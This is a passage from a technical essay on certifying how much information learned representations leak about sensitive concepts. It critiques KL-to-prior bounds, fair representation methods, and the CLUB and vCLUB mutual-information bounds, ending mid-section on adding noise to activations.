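Without further assumptions, this runs into the lottery problem. An audit of 10,000 biographies would almost always miss a one-in-a-million biography whose divergence is large enough to dominate the average.

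Clipping removes the problem. Before adding noise, the encoder shrinks any vector longer than a fixed length R to length R. Every divergence then lies between 0 and R²/(2σ²) nats, and Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

I(Z;X) ≤ (average over n samples) + (R²/(2σ²))·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

With R = σ, 10,000 samples and 99% confidence, the margin is only 0.011 bits. With R = 10σ it is 1.09 bits, which is more than a yes-or-no concept can leak. The designer must fix R, σ and r before drawing the audit samples, or fit them on separate data, because tuning r to the audit sample makes the average too low. Clipping also gives a limit of R²/(2σ²) that holds for every population and needs no samples, so the designer can set this limit through the choice of noise level.

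If the encoder is already in use without clipping, the auditor has a partial remedy for concepts with few values. The auditor treats "this vector is longer than R" as an extra signal released alongside Z, which can only increase the leak. If none of 10,000 audited vectors exceeds R, the true share of such vectors is below 0.046% with 99% confidence. For a two-valued concept, the signal and everything those rare vectors reveal then add at most about 0.006 bits, and the calculation for bounded vectors covers the rest.

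Estimates with fitted densities need a similar condition. Li proves a high-confidence error limit for them, assuming that the fitted log ratio has thin tails, which holds if the fitted densities stay between two positive constants. The limit has a sampling term, which shrinks as the evaluation sample grows, and an error term for each fitted density. To make the density error terms small, Li assumes that the true conditional density is smooth to an order above half the combined dimension of the two variables, which means more than 384 derivatives for a 768-dimensional Z. A designer who adds the noise knows p(z|x) exactly, so the error term for the conditional density disappears for I(Z;X).

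## How well do KL-to-prior bounds work in fair representation learning?

KL-to-prior bounds work fairly well as training penalties but have so far failed as certificates. The prior is the fixed distribution r used in place of the unknown density of Z. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers in fair representation learning used such bounds to train noisy encoders that hide attributes such as sex or age. These encoders often leaked less information about the attributes than adversarially trained ones, but none had a usable limit on how much they leaked.

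### A decoder that counts the useful content

Moyer and colleagues start from the identity that relates the leak to the information about the whole input:

I(Z;C) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|C)

A KL term bounds I(Z;X) from above. The difference stays an upper bound only if I(Z;X|C), the useful content, gets a lower bound, and a decoder supplies one. The decoder receives Z and C and assigns a probability d(x|z,c) to each possible input. Like a probe's cross-entropy, its average loss can't fall below the true conditional entropy, here H(X|Z,C), so

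I(Z;X|C) ≥ H(X|C) − E[−log d(X|Z,C)]

and therefore

I(Z;C) ≤ I(Z;X) + E[−log d(X|Z,C)] − H(X|C)

The training loss is the main task's loss plus a multiple of the first two terms. Because the decoder receives C as an input, storing C in Z doesn't help reconstruction, while the KL term penalizes every bit that Z holds. The encoder takes only X as input, so a company can use it without knowing an applicant's gender.

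I(Z;X) is also unknown, so Moyer and colleagues replace it with the average KL divergence between the encoder densities of two randomly chosen inputs. The divergence has a closed form for Gaussians, and its average equals the leave-one-out bound with batches of two, which is valid but very loose.

### The entropy that drops out of training

Decoder-based objectives leave the unknown constant H(X|C) in the bound. The encoder cannot change it, so Moyer and colleagues drop it from training.

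In the earlier example, X consists of C and two unrelated signs, and Z contains all three with noise. I(Z;X) is 1.458 bits and the best possible decoder has a loss of 1.028 bits, so the objective is 2.486 bits. Removing the coordinate for C lowers it to 2.000 bits. The drop of 0.486 bits equals the leak that was removed, so training on this objective favors removing the leak. But concluding from the value of 2.000 that no leak remains requires knowing that H(X|C) is 2 bits. If H(X|C) were 1.5 bits, the same value would allow a leak of 0.5 bits.

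For real data, the auditor has to estimate H(X|C) from samples. The formula subtracts H(X|C), so the auditor needs a lower limit on it, but fitting a language model to the biographies gives a cross-entropy, which is an upper limit. The birthday argument also shows that any valid lower limit must be low. If 10,000 biographies came from a list of 10 billion equally likely texts, the chance of seeing any text twice would be at most 0.5%, so the sample would look like one from an unlimited list. A distribution-free lower limit can therefore rarely exceed 33 bits, the entropy of a choice from that list. A 50-word biography at perhaps 5 bits per word has about 250 bits of entropy, so the "certified" leak would be over 200 bits.

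When X is an activation, H(X|C) depends on the units. Doubling all 768 coordinates adds 768 bits to both H(X|C) and the decoder's loss, but the leak stays the same. Shrinking the coordinates enough makes the training objective negative, so its value is meaningless without the constant H(X|C).

### What fresh probes found

Moyer and colleagues tested their encoder on two datasets of personal records. German covers 1,000 people, with credit score as the task and age group as the concept. Adult, the census dataset from the flow experiments, covers 45,222 people here, again with income as the task and sex as the concept. They compared their encoder with the Variational Fair Autoencoder, which penalises differences between the groups' average features, and with an adversarial method by Xie and colleagues. After training each encoder, they trained new probes on its output.

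| Method | German: probe | German: task | Adult: probe | Adult: task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority guess | 72.5% | 69.5% | 67.5% | 75.2% |
| Variational Fair Autoencoder | 71.7% | 72.0% | 88.2% | 84.2% |
| Xie and colleagues | 81.1% | 69.5% | 88.8% | 83.1% |
| Moyer and colleagues | 69.8% | 71.0% | 77.6% | 84.2% |

The German dataset is too small to support much of a conclusion. On Adult, the new method hid sex much better than the other two without lowering task accuracy, and this held for probes with zero to three hidden layers. But it didn't erase sex, since a probe could still predict it with 77.6% accuracy. By Fano's inequality, that accuracy implies a leak of at least 0.14 bits if it holds for the whole population. The corresponding minimum for the Variational Fair Autoencoder is 0.39 bits.

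### A true bound that limits everything

Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, wanted users to set the limit on unfairness themselves. Their encoder maximises the useful content I(Z;X|C) subject to I(Z;C) < ε. It can take C as an input, so they bound the information that Z holds about X and C together:

I(Z;C) ≤ I(Z;X,C) ≤ E[D(p(z|X,C) ‖ r(z))]

Call the right-hand side B. No trained network has to be optimal for this bound to be valid. Written out exactly,

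B = I(Z;C) + I(Z;X|C) + D(p(z)‖r(z))

The encoder should maximise the middle term, so a tight limit on B also removes useful content. In one experiment on Adult, Song and colleagues set the limit at 10, and the trained encoder reached B = 9.95. They estimated the useful content at 9.94 and the leak at 0.08. The encoder can leak at most 1 bit (0.69 nats) about sex, so a bound of 9.95 certifies nothing in either unit. To certify a leak of at most 0.1, they would have had to cut the useful content from 9.94 to at most 0.1 as well.

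The estimates also can't all be right. The leak and the useful content should add up to at most B, but 0.08 + 9.94 is 10.02, which exceeds B by 0.07, almost as much as the estimated leak. Song and colleagues estimated both the leak and the useful content with kernel density estimates of each group's vectors, which can err in either direction.

By Fano's inequality, a tight limit also caps accuracy on the task, because B bounds the information about any label that depends on the person's record. The table uses the class shares from Moyer and colleagues' version of the Adult dataset.

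| Limit on B (bits) | Highest accuracy for sex | Highest accuracy for income |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% | 75.2% |
| 0.01 | 68.4% | 75.8% |
| 0.1 | 75.1% | 80.7% |
| 0.5 | 91.8% | 94.5% |

At 0.01 bits, sex is well hidden, but an income classifier can beat the majority guess by at most 0.6 points. At 0.5 bits, the bound allows much more accurate prediction of income, but also of sex. Both accuracy limits rise together because B doesn't depend on what the information is about. The 80.7% is also optimistic, since reaching it would require all the information the bound allows to be about income, leaving none for any other task.

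### The tighter constraint and its adversary

To avoid this loss, Song and colleagues add a constraint that concerns only C. An adversary a(c|z) predicts the attribute from Z, and the constraint limits

E[log a(C|Z) − log p(C)]

If p(C) matches the true label frequencies, this is H(C) minus the adversary's cross-entropy, the same lower bound any probe gives. Song and colleagues prove that adding ℓ turns it into an upper bound, where ℓ is at least the average KL divergence between the true p(c|z) and the adversary's predictions. For the XOR signs and a linear adversary, the constraint equals 0 and ℓ is 1 bit, so the corrected bound is 1 bit. The theorem is correct, but an auditor doesn't know ℓ. Song and colleagues say that only an optimal adversary guarantees the bound, and they recommend the KL constraint to users who value true guarantees over useful content.

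They also adjusted the constraint weights automatically during training, raising a constraint's weight while the encoder violates it and lowering it otherwise. One training run therefore replaces a search over 25 combinations of weights. They list four earlier methods that approximately solve the same problem with fixed weights, and three of these give the KL constraint a weight of zero.

Song and colleagues used kernel estimates of the leak instead of training fresh probes for the attribute. On Adult, with a limit of 0.10, the estimates ranged from 0.06 to 0.10, depending on how often they updated the adversary. On Health, a set of over 60,000 patient records where C combines age and gender into 18 groups, the limit was 0.30 and the estimates ranged from 0.17 to 0.28. When they added the income task to training on Adult, a version with fixed weights predicted income with 82.9% accuracy,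 and the shares of men and women it classified as high earners differed by 3.7 points. LAFTR, a purely adversarial method, had 82.1% accuracy and a difference of 2.9 points.

### From bits to the gap between groups

Fairness rules usually limit the demographic disparity of decisions, also called the parity gap. FARE certifies this gap directly by counting outputs, but an upper bound on mutual information also limits it, as Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) prove in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*. They point out that the data processing inequality limits how much information a decision can carry about C but doesn't by itself limit the gap.

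TV(P₀,P₁) is the largest gap that any decision rule can have, so it is enough to bound TV by the leak. Let π be the share of people in group 1. The distribution P₀ lies π·TV from the overall distribution of Z, and P₁ lies (1−π)·TV from it. Applying Pinsker's inequality to each group and averaging gives, in bits,

I(Z;C) ≥ 2.89·[(1−π)·π² + π·(1−π)²]·gap² = 2.89·π(1−π)·gap²

With equal groups, a leak of 0.01 bits allows a gap of at most 11.8 points. Gupta and colleagues use an inequality that is sharper than Pinsker's for large distances, but they bound the gap by the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation distance, so their formula allows a gap of about 24 points for the same leak.

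The factor π(1−π) makes the guarantee much weaker for small groups. If one group makes up 1% of the population, a bound of 0.01 bits allows a gap of up to 59 points. A gap nearly that large is possible, since a rule that approves 77.5% of the small group and 22.5% of everyone else reveals less than 0.01 bits about group membership. Mutual information averages over people, so a leak about a small minority barely increases it. An auditor who wants to protect such a group should certify total variation distance, which gives both groups equal weight.

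A small I(Z;C) also doesn't guarantee that Z is equally useful for both groups. Critics of parity note that a firm can satisfy it by hiring the best candidates from one group and random candidates from the other. Gupta and colleagues reply that limiting I(Z;C) prevents this, since nobody who sees only Z can tell the groups apart well enough to treat them differently. But the encoder can still treat them differently when it produces Z. Suppose half of each group is qualified, and the encoder releases the true qualification for men and a coin flip for women. Z has the same distribution in both groups, so I(Z;C) = 0, but a firm that hires on Z gets qualified men and randomly chosen women.

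### Replacing the decoder with a contrastive estimate

Gupta and colleagues bound the leak with the same difference as Moyer and colleagues, and they use a standard normal prior for I(Z;X). But they estimate the useful content without a decoder. They train a scoring function f that has to pick out, from M vectors that all belong to people with the same label, the one that came from input x:

I(Z;X|C) ≥ E[log( e^f(Z,X,C) / ((1/M)·Σⱼ e^f(Zⱼ,X,C)) )]

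The unknown constant H(X|C) no longer appears. As with the same-label batches earlier, subtracting this estimate from the KL term gives a valid upper bound on average, but the estimate can't exceed log M.

In practice, Gupta and colleagues subtract the contrastive term twice, because a multiplier of 2 gave better trade-offs between accuracy and parity. The trained quantity therefore estimates I(Z;X) − 2·I(Z;X|C), which need not be an upper bound on the leak, I(Z;C). In the example with C and two unrelated signs, it would be 1.458 − 1.944 = −0.486 bits, while the actual leak is +0.486. Their parity theorem still holds for the true leak, but the value from training can't be used in it. An auditor could recompute the bound with a multiplier of 1 on new data, and whether the result is below 1 bit would then depend on the log M cap.

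Gupta and colleagues also changed the reward for task information. If income correlates with sex, maximising I(Z;Y) for the task label Y rewards the encoder for storing information about sex. They instead maximise I(Z;Y|C) by also giving C to the income predictor during training. In their comparison, this sharply reduced the parity gap with only a slight loss of accuracy.

### A comparison on the same data

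Gupta and colleagues re-tested the two earlier methods on Adult and on Heritage Health, where the data cover about 51,000 patients and the concept is age, split into nine bands. They encoded each person as eight numbers, trained ordinary classifiers on these numbers, and recorded the average accuracy and the largest parity gap over five runs. They ran each method at many settings and scored it by the share of the achievable combinations of accuracy and parity that it covers, with 1 as the maximum.

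| Method | Adult, one hidden layer | Adult, two hidden layers | Health, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 0.307 | 0.246 | 0.319 |
| Song and colleagues | 0.251 | 0.189 | 0.202 |
| Moyer and colleagues | 0.182 | 0.105 | 0.191 |
| LAFTR | 0.155 | 0.105 | not applicable |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0 |
| Adversarial Forgetting | 0.087 | 0.070 | 0.156 |

On Adult, the method of Song and colleagues was competitive when the parity gap had to be small, but it didn't gain accuracy when users allowed a larger gap. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the loose KL bound, which penalises all information about X. The problem with the decoder-based method is that a good reconstruction has to preserve most of the input. In a direct comparison, the contrastive version reached lower parity gaps.

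Gupta and colleagues describe their method as not very sensitive to the downstream classifier, but its score on Adult fell by a fifth when the classifier had a second hidden layer. For their own encoder, they report parity gaps but not how accurately fresh probes predict sex. They did train probes on the output of MaxEnt-ARL and Adversarial Forgetting, and found that rescaling each coordinate let probes recover the concept again, even a probe with the same architecture as the training adversary. Adding a similar normalisation step to the adversary during training hardly helped.

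### Language models since 2025

All these results come from tables of personal records and encoders with at most 30 outputs. As of October 2026, no published work seems to have tested any of the three methods on a language model's activations. I expect the loose KL bound to do worse on them, because they hold far more information that a user wants to keep.

In related experiments from *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026), a bottleneck layer reduced gender leakage from speech embeddings much more than adversarial training did, as measured by linear and nonlinear probes. It also removed information needed to verify who was speaking.

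*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) audits vectors exported from language models that summarise health records. Adversarial training made the recorded gender harder to recover from the last token's vector, but probes still scored well above the 50% chance level. An averaged vector that the training hadn't targeted still revealed gender almost perfectly, and a certificate for the last token's vector would not have covered this leak.

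Recent work on debiasing language models often frames its objectives in terms of mutual information but provides no usable upper bound. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a recruitment tool whose training penalises the mutual information between gender and the tool's hidden representations. The penalty comes from an auxiliary network that predicts gender, so it gives an auditor only a lower bound on that information. *DR.GAP* (2025) sets out an objective that rewards information about the answer and penalises gender stereotypes, but it approximates this objective through prompting and doesn't estimate the terms.

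Other papers use the contrastive log-ratio bound of Cheng and colleagues. *FairEnc* (2026), which presents a vision-language model for detecting glaucoma, considers the bound better suited to fairness than MINE or InfoNCE, for the same reason as Cheng and colleagues. *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs* (2025) applies it to recommender systems. That paper's proposition requires the true conditional density of one variable given the other, but its training substitutes a learned Gaussian.

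## Does the contrastive log-ratio bound certify anything?

The contrastive log-ratio upper bound, or CLUB, certifies a limit on how much Z leaks about the concept only if the auditor knows the true probability of each label given Z, or the true density of Z given each label. Nobody knows either one for real activations. Cheng and colleagues proposed a learned version, vCLUB, which replaces the unknown density with a trained model. Most papers that cite the bound use vCLUB, which can equal zero even when Z determines the concept completely.

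### The bound with the true density

CLUB compares real pairs of vector and label with shuffled ones. Draw a random input with vector Z and label C, and let C′ be the label of another random input, so that C′ has nothing to do with Z. Then

CLUB = E[log p(C|Z)] − E[log p(C′|Z)]

The first term is the average log probability of the true label given the vector, and the second is the same average for a random label. If Z and C are independent, the two terms are equal.

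To see why CLUB is an upper bound, subtract I(Z;C) = E[log p(C|Z)] − E[log p(C)]. The first terms cancel. Since C and C′ have the same distribution, what remains is

CLUB − I(Z;C) = E[log (p(C′) / p(C′|Z))] = D(p(c)p(z) ‖ p(c,z))

The last step multiplies the numerator and the denominator by p(Z). The gap is therefore a KL divergence, so it is never negative and is zero only when Z and C are independent. Cheng and colleagues reach the same conclusion through Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms).

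Mutual information is the divergence of the joint distribution from the product of the marginals. CLUB exceeds it by the same divergence with the two distributions swapped, so CLUB is the sum of both directions. Using p(z|c) instead of p(c|z) gives the same value, because the factor by which they differ, p(c)/p(z), cancels between CLUB's two terms.

For the noisy copy that is wrong 10% of the time, the KL divergences in the two directions are 0.531 and 0.737 bits. CLUB is their sum, 1.268 bits, which exceeds the 1-bit maximum for the mutual information. The table shows results for different error rates.

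| Error rate of the copy | True leak (bits) | CLUB (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |
| 44.1% | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 30% | 0.119 | 0.244 |
| 20% | 0.278 | 0.600 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 1.268 |
| 1% | 0.919 | 3.248 |

Near independence, the two directions of the divergence are almost equal, so CLUB is about twice the leak. An auditor could accept this, since a bound of 0.02 bits instead of 0.01 raises the cap on probe accuracy from 55.9% to 58.3%. But once the copy's true leak exceeds about 0.44 bits, CLUB is above 1 bit, the most a binary concept can leak, and the bound is uninformative.

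The label plus Gaussian noise, with a true leak of 0.486 bits, behaves the same way. The log density of the noise is a constant minus half the squared distance between z and the label. With the true label, that squared distance averages 1. A random label is wrong half the time, and a wrong label adds 4 to the average, so the average is 3. The bound is half the difference, which is 1 nat, or 1.44 bits.

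CLUB can also be infinite when the leak is tiny. Suppose one biography in a thousand gets a vector that only men's biographies get, and all the others reveal nothing. The leak is at most about 0.001 bits, but shuffling will sometimes pair one of those vectors with a woman's label, which has probability zero given that vector. The logarithm of zero makes the second term minus infinity, and CLUB subtracts that term.

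A designer who adds the noise knows p(z|x), the density of Z given the whole input, and can use it in CLUB to bound I(Z;X). The result equals the leave-one-out bound with a batch of two. With the same Gaussian noise for every input, it is

CLUB = E[‖μ(X) − μ(X′)‖²] / (2σ²) nats

where X′ is a second random input. The average squared distance between two random points is twice their average squared distance from the mean. So CLUB is exactly twice the bound one gets from a Gaussian r centred at the mean of μ(X) with the variance of the noise. In the two-point example, N(0, 1) gave 0.721 bits and CLUB gives 1.443. With noise of this kind, CLUB is never the better certificate, and like any bound on I(Z;X) it also counts the useful content.

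### Putting a learned model in place of the density

When the true density is unknown, Cheng and colleagues train a model q, usually a neural network, and use it in the same formula:

vCLUB = E[log q(C|Z)] − E[log q(C′|Z)]

Here q is simply a probe. Write q(c,z) = q(c|z)p(z) for the joint distribution that the probe would imply. Each of the two terms then splits into a true part and an error:

E[log q(C|Z)] = E[log p(C|Z)] − D(p(c,z) ‖ q(c,z))

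E[log q(C′|Z)] = E[log p(C′)] − D(p(c)p(z) ‖ q(c,z))

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

vCLUB = I(Z;C) + D(p(c)p(z) ‖ q(c,z)) − D(p(c,z) ‖ q(c,z))

The two errors have opposite signs, so vCLUB is an upper bound if q is at least as close to the true joint distribution as to the product of the marginals (Theorem 3.2 of Cheng and colleagues). Their proof shows that this condition is also necessary, and they state that vCLUB no longer guarantees an upper bound.

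Their Corollary 3.3 covers the case where the condition fails. If the average KL divergence between p(c|z) and q(c|z) is at most ε, vCLUB is then too low by less than ε. Together, the theorem and the corollary imply that vCLUB plus ε is always an upper bound. Cheng and colleagues argue that a large enough network makes ε small.

Finding ε is difficult because it must be at least as large as the probe's excess loss, H_q(C|Z) − H(C|Z). An auditor can measure the first term on held-out data, but the second is unknown. Anyone who knew it could compute the leak directly as H(C) − H(C|Z) and would not need a bound.

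One can try to get rid of the unknown entropy by writing it as H(C) − I(Z;C). The corrected inequality then reads

I(Z;C) ≤ vCLUB + H_q(C|Z) − H(C) + I(Z;C)

and the leak cancels. What is left is vCLUB ≥ H(C) − H_q(C|Z), which holds for every probe and every representation. So the only thing that is certain about vCLUB is that it is no smaller than the probe's own lower bound on the leak.

Modelling p(z|c) instead of p(c|z) doesn't help, because the correction then requires the differential entropy of Z within each class, which for high-dimensional vectors is even harder to determine than H(C|Z). With the hidden cells, every probe trained on 10,000 samples would have an excess loss of about 1 bit, and vCLUB would be close to zero.

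### For a two-valued concept, vCLUB is a covariance

With two labels, vCLUB reduces to a familiar statistic. Code the labels as 0 and 1, and let ℓ(z) = log [q(1|z)/q(0|z)] be the probe's logit, its log odds for label 1. Then

log q(c|z) = log q(0|z) + c·ℓ(z)

The term log q(0|z) doesn't involve the label, so it has the same average over real and shuffled pairs and cancels. This leaves

vCLUB = E[C·ℓ(Z)] − E[C]·E[ℓ(Z)] = Cov(C, ℓ(Z))

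If a share π of inputs has label 1, the covariance is π(1−π) times the difference between the two classes' average logits. When the two labels are equally common, vCLUB is a quarter of that difference. For a concept with more than two values, vCLUB is a sum of such covariances, one per label.

The value therefore depends on how confident the probe is, as the four probes for the noisy copy show. Each is right 90% of the time, and the true leak is 0.531 bits.

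| Probability on the guess | Probe's lower bound (bits) | vCLUB (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.531 | 1.268 |
| 0.8 | 0.478 | 0.800 |
| 0.6 | 0.205 | 0.234 |
| 0.999 | 0.002 | 3.986 |

The probe that produced the 0.234-bit figure is right 90% of the time. If that figure were an upper bound on the mutual information, Fano's inequality would limit every probe to about 78% accuracy.

Now take the two signs whose comparison gives the concept. A linear probe has the logit w·z + b, so

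Cov(C, ℓ(Z)) = π(1−π) · w·(mean of Z for label 1 − mean of Z for label 0)

Both class means are (0, 0), so vCLUB is zero for every linear probe, even though the leak is 1 bit. The decomposition gives the same result. The best linear probe outputs ½ everywhere, which matches the product of the marginals exactly but differs from the joint distribution by a KL divergence of 1 bit, so vCLUB = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The exact CLUB is infinite because each pair of signs rules out one of the labels.

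A linear probe also gives a vCLUB of zero for any representation whose class means are equal, which is the condition that prevents linear probes from predicting the concept. So such a zero at best confirms linear erasure.

A Gaussian model of Z within each class is closer to what Cheng and colleagues use in their experiments, but it does no better on this example if it gives each coordinate its own mean and variance. The same algebra gives the covariance between C and the log ratio of the two class densities. That log ratio is a sum of separate functions of S₁ and S₂, and each sign has the same distribution under both labels, so the covariance is zero. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix would detect the product of the two signs. It would miss the parity of three signs, because every mean and every pairwise covariance would be the same in both classes.

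The bound can still hold when the model is somewhat wrong. In the two-point example, a model that places the class centres at ±m instead of ±1 gives a vCLUB of m nats. The true leak is 0.337 nats, so vCLUB falls below it only when the model places the centres at less than about a third of their true distance from zero.

More generally, when the leak is weak, vCLUB with a calibrated probe is an upper bound on the leak only if the probe's output contains at least about half of the leaked information. A probe is calibrated if, among inputs to which it gives probability 0.7, label 1 occurs 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. For such a probe, vCLUB equals the exact CLUB between C and the probe's output, which near independence is about twice the information that the output contains about C. An auditor can't check whether the probe meets this condition without knowing the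 size of the leak.

### An encoder that moves while the probe lags

In training, vCLUB serves as a penalty. The algorithm of Cheng and colleagues alternates between adjusting q to raise the likelihood of the current batch and adjusting the encoder to lower the vCLUB computed with that q. The second step changes the relation between Z and C, which leaves q out of date. Cheng and colleagues point this out, so they update q in every iteration.

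Suppose the encoder outputs Z = a·C plus standard normal noise, where C = ±1 and the encoder can choose a. If q fits perfectly at a = 1 and then stays fixed, vCLUB equals a nats.

| Encoder's a | vCLUB with the old probe (bits) | True leak (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0.486 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1.44 | 0.486 |
| −3 | −4.33 | over 0.98 |

Mutual information is never negative, but vCLUB has no lower limit. An encoder that minimizes the penalty against an outdated probe q moves past a = 0, where the concept is gone, and then separates the classes again in the opposite direction. Once q adapts to the new encoder, the penalty becomes positive and pushes a back toward zero. Whether a settles near zero or keeps oscillating depends on how fast the encoder and q each learn.

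Training q much faster than the encoder reduces the lag, and refitting q from scratch at every step would remove it, but neither lets q represent more functions. If an encoder hides the concept in the product of two signs, vCLUB is zero for every linear probe, even a converged one, while the representation keeps the full bit about the concept. Larger networks also miss some encodings, though more complicated ones. vCLUB is also near zero when the adversary's logits barely correlate with the label, so using it in place of the adversary's loss would not have revealed the leak that Elazar and Goldberg found with fresh classifiers.

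### The simulations

Cheng and colleagues tested vCLUB on data whose true mutual information is known. They drew pairs of 20-dimensional Gaussian vectors in which matching coordinates have correlation ρ, and set ρ so that the mutual information was 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 nats. At each value they trained the estimators on 4,000 batches of 64 pairs. The model q was a Gaussian whose mean and variance came from a network with one hidden layer of 15 units. In a second version, they mixed the coordinates of one vector and cubed them. This transformation is invertible, so it leaves the mutual information unchanged.

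The lower-bound estimators (MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE) mostly underestimated the true mutual information, while vCLUB overestimated it and had the lowest bias of the methods compared. Cheng and colleagues take these results as support for their analysis of the learned version.

The exact CLUB for this setup has a closed form, which shows how far the learned version was from it. With true mutual information −(d/2)·ln(1−ρ²), adding the two directions of the KL divergence gives

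CLUB = dρ²/(1−ρ²) nats

| True mutual information (nats) | Exact CLUB (nats) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 16.4 |
| 8 | 24.5 |
| 10 | 34.4 |

When the true mutual information is 10 nats, the exact bound exceeds it by more than 24 nats. With batches of 64, InfoNCE cannot exceed ln 64, about 4.2 nats, so if its estimate was between 0 and that limit, it was off by at most 10 nats. If vCLUB had a lower bias than InfoNCE at 10 nats too, its estimate was below about 20 nats, at least 14 below the exact bound.

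The size of the network explains part of the shortfall. The mean of one vector given the other varies in all 20 dimensions, but a network with 15 hidden units can follow at most 15 of them. Even a perfect fit in those 15 would give a vCLUB of 25.8 nats instead of 34.4. The bias was therefore small because two errors partly cancelled. The gap between the exact bound and the mutual information raised the estimate, and the poor fit of q lowered it. The first error was larger in these simulations, but the second can be larger when the fit is poorer or when the network cannot represent the dependence at all, as with the signs.

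A better network would make vCLUB more likely to be a true upper bound on mutual information but less accurate as an estimate of it. Its accuracy in the simulations is therefore not evidence that the learned version is a reliable bound.

The simulations also didn't use a label as either variable, and they leave out the range of mutual information that matters for erasure. A two-valued concept can leak at most 0.69 nats, but the smallest value tested was 2 nats.

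The batch formula is also slightly biased, although Cheng and colleagues call it unbiased. Its average over shuffled pairs includes each vector paired with its own partner, which makes the expected value too low by a fraction 1/N for batches of N, or 1.6% with 64 pairs. Leaving out the matched pairs removes the bias.

### How later papers describe the bound

The original paper states the caveat, and *CLOOB* states a similar one for the leave-one-out bound, but several recent papers leave it out.

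*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, December 2025) is the clearest case, and it shares an author with the original paper. The researchers study reward models, which score a language model's answers in place of human judges during training. These models often learn to prefer longer answers, so the researchers penalise the dependence between the model's hidden states and a bias label. In an appendix, they try to prove that vCLUB is an upper bound for any q. They prove the inequality for the true conditional density, then replace that density with q and describe the result as a practical upper bound for minimisation.

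In Li and colleagues' length experiment, the binary label records whether the preferred answer is longer than the rejected one, and q is a two-layer classifier. The penalty is therefore the covariance between the label and the classifier's logit, which is zero for any hidden states if the classifier's output is constant. So the claim that the bound holds for any q is false in this experiment.

Their results don't depend on it, though. The correlation between answer length and reward fell from 0.533 for the standard model to 0.468 with the penalty, the lowest of the methods they compared. That is still far from zero, so the scores still carry information about length, though the test used absolute lengths and different data from the training. The penalty worked much better on formatting. The standard reward model preferred answers in bold type 89.0% of the time and answers laid out as lists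 92.5% of the time. With the penalty, these rates fell to 51.2% and 52.0%, where 50% means no preference.

Li and colleagues also used a learning rate of 0.001 for the classifier and 0.000002 for the reward model, so the classifier should lag only slightly behind the reward model.

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Mask Invariant Mutual Information for Masked Image Modeling*, train image models to fill in hidden parts of a picture, and use vCLUB to limit how much information the internal features keep about the input. They fit a Gaussian q by maximum likelihood, as the original algorithm prescribes, and call their loss "the upper bound of MI presented in CLUB", although it uses the learned q in place of the true conditional density. After 400 passes through the training data, their model classified ImageNet pictures with 83.9% accuracy, half a point better than the standard method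 after 1,600. Classification accuracy doesn't show whether the loss was ever above the mutual information.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TOIB*, use the bound to separate signals for different users of a wireless channel. In Lemma 1, they state the inequality with the true density and describe the learned version as an accurate approximation. They then call the result an upper bound.

More importantly, Wang and colleagues' algorithm updates q by gradient ascent on vCLUB, whereas Cheng and colleagues maximise the likelihood. When the target is a binary label, the covariance form shows that doubling a probe's logits doubles vCLUB. So if the probe has found any dependence, vCLUB has no maximum, and it grows for as long as training continues. Shrinking the variance of a Gaussian model of a continuous variable has the same effect. The final value then depends on the learning rate and the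 number of steps. Wang and colleagues describe this phase as "tightening inter-user MI upper bounds", but raising an upper bound loosens it unless it started below the true value.

In their simulations of image classification for two users over a fading channel, the method was 2 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the same model without the penalty. So the penalty may help even with an estimator of this kind.

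### What the bound is still good for

vCLUB has practical advantages over the alternatives as a training penalty because it is a plain average of log probabilities. It avoids the logarithm of an average that made the leave-one-out bound numerically unstable. One shuffled partner per example also gives the same expected value as the whole batch, so computation grows in proportion to the batch size instead of its square.

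Cheng and colleagues compared the penalties on two tasks. On MNIST, they repeated the information bottleneck experiment of Alemi and colleagues and measured classification errors.

| Penalty on I(Z;X) | Classification errors |
|---|---|
| KL to a standard normal prior | 1.13% |
| CLUB, exact density | 1.12% |
| vCLUB, learned density | 1.10% |
| vCLUB, one shuffled partner | 1.06% |

The differences are tiny, with seven images out of 10,000 separating the first row from the last. Still, the learned density did no worse than the exact one, and only the exact version gives a valid bound. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the extra randomness helps the model generalise.

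The second task was to transfer a classifier from one set of images to another without labels for the second set. The model splits each image's representation into a content part and a domain part, and the penalty lowers the mutual information between the two. From MNIST to its variant MNIST-M, the sampled version of vCLUB reached 94.6% accuracy. MINE, the best of the lower bounds, reached 88.4%, and training without any adaptation reached 59.9%. The leave-one-out bound reached 76.2% and failed to train on one of the harder pairs. These scores measure how well the classifier transfers, not how much domain information was left in the content part.

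vCLUB can also give an auditor evidence of a leak, but not evidence that there is none. If Z and C are independent, vCLUB is exactly zero for any q, so a value clearly above or below zero on held-out data shows that erasure is incomplete. A value near zero shows only that this probe's logits don't correlate with the label.

The same probe also gives the Barber–Agakov lower bound, since both formulas use the same log probabilities. An auditor who has only a trained q should report that bound instead of vCLUB, because vCLUB can be larger or smaller than the leak.

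## How much noise must be added to an activation to bound the leak?

A designer can bound the leak by adding noise to the activation, without training a probe or fitting a density. For an activation with 768 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, keeping the leak below 0.01 nats requires noise with a standard deviation of about 196 in each coordinate if the designer knows nothing about how the classes differ. If the two classes are known to lie close together, noise a few times the activation's standard deviation is enough, but samples can rarely establish this.

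### Clip, add noise, release

The recipe is the clipping described earlier: limit every vector to length R, add independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each coordinate, and release only the sum, Z. If μ(X) is the clipped vector, which may already have gone through an erasure method, the variational bound gives

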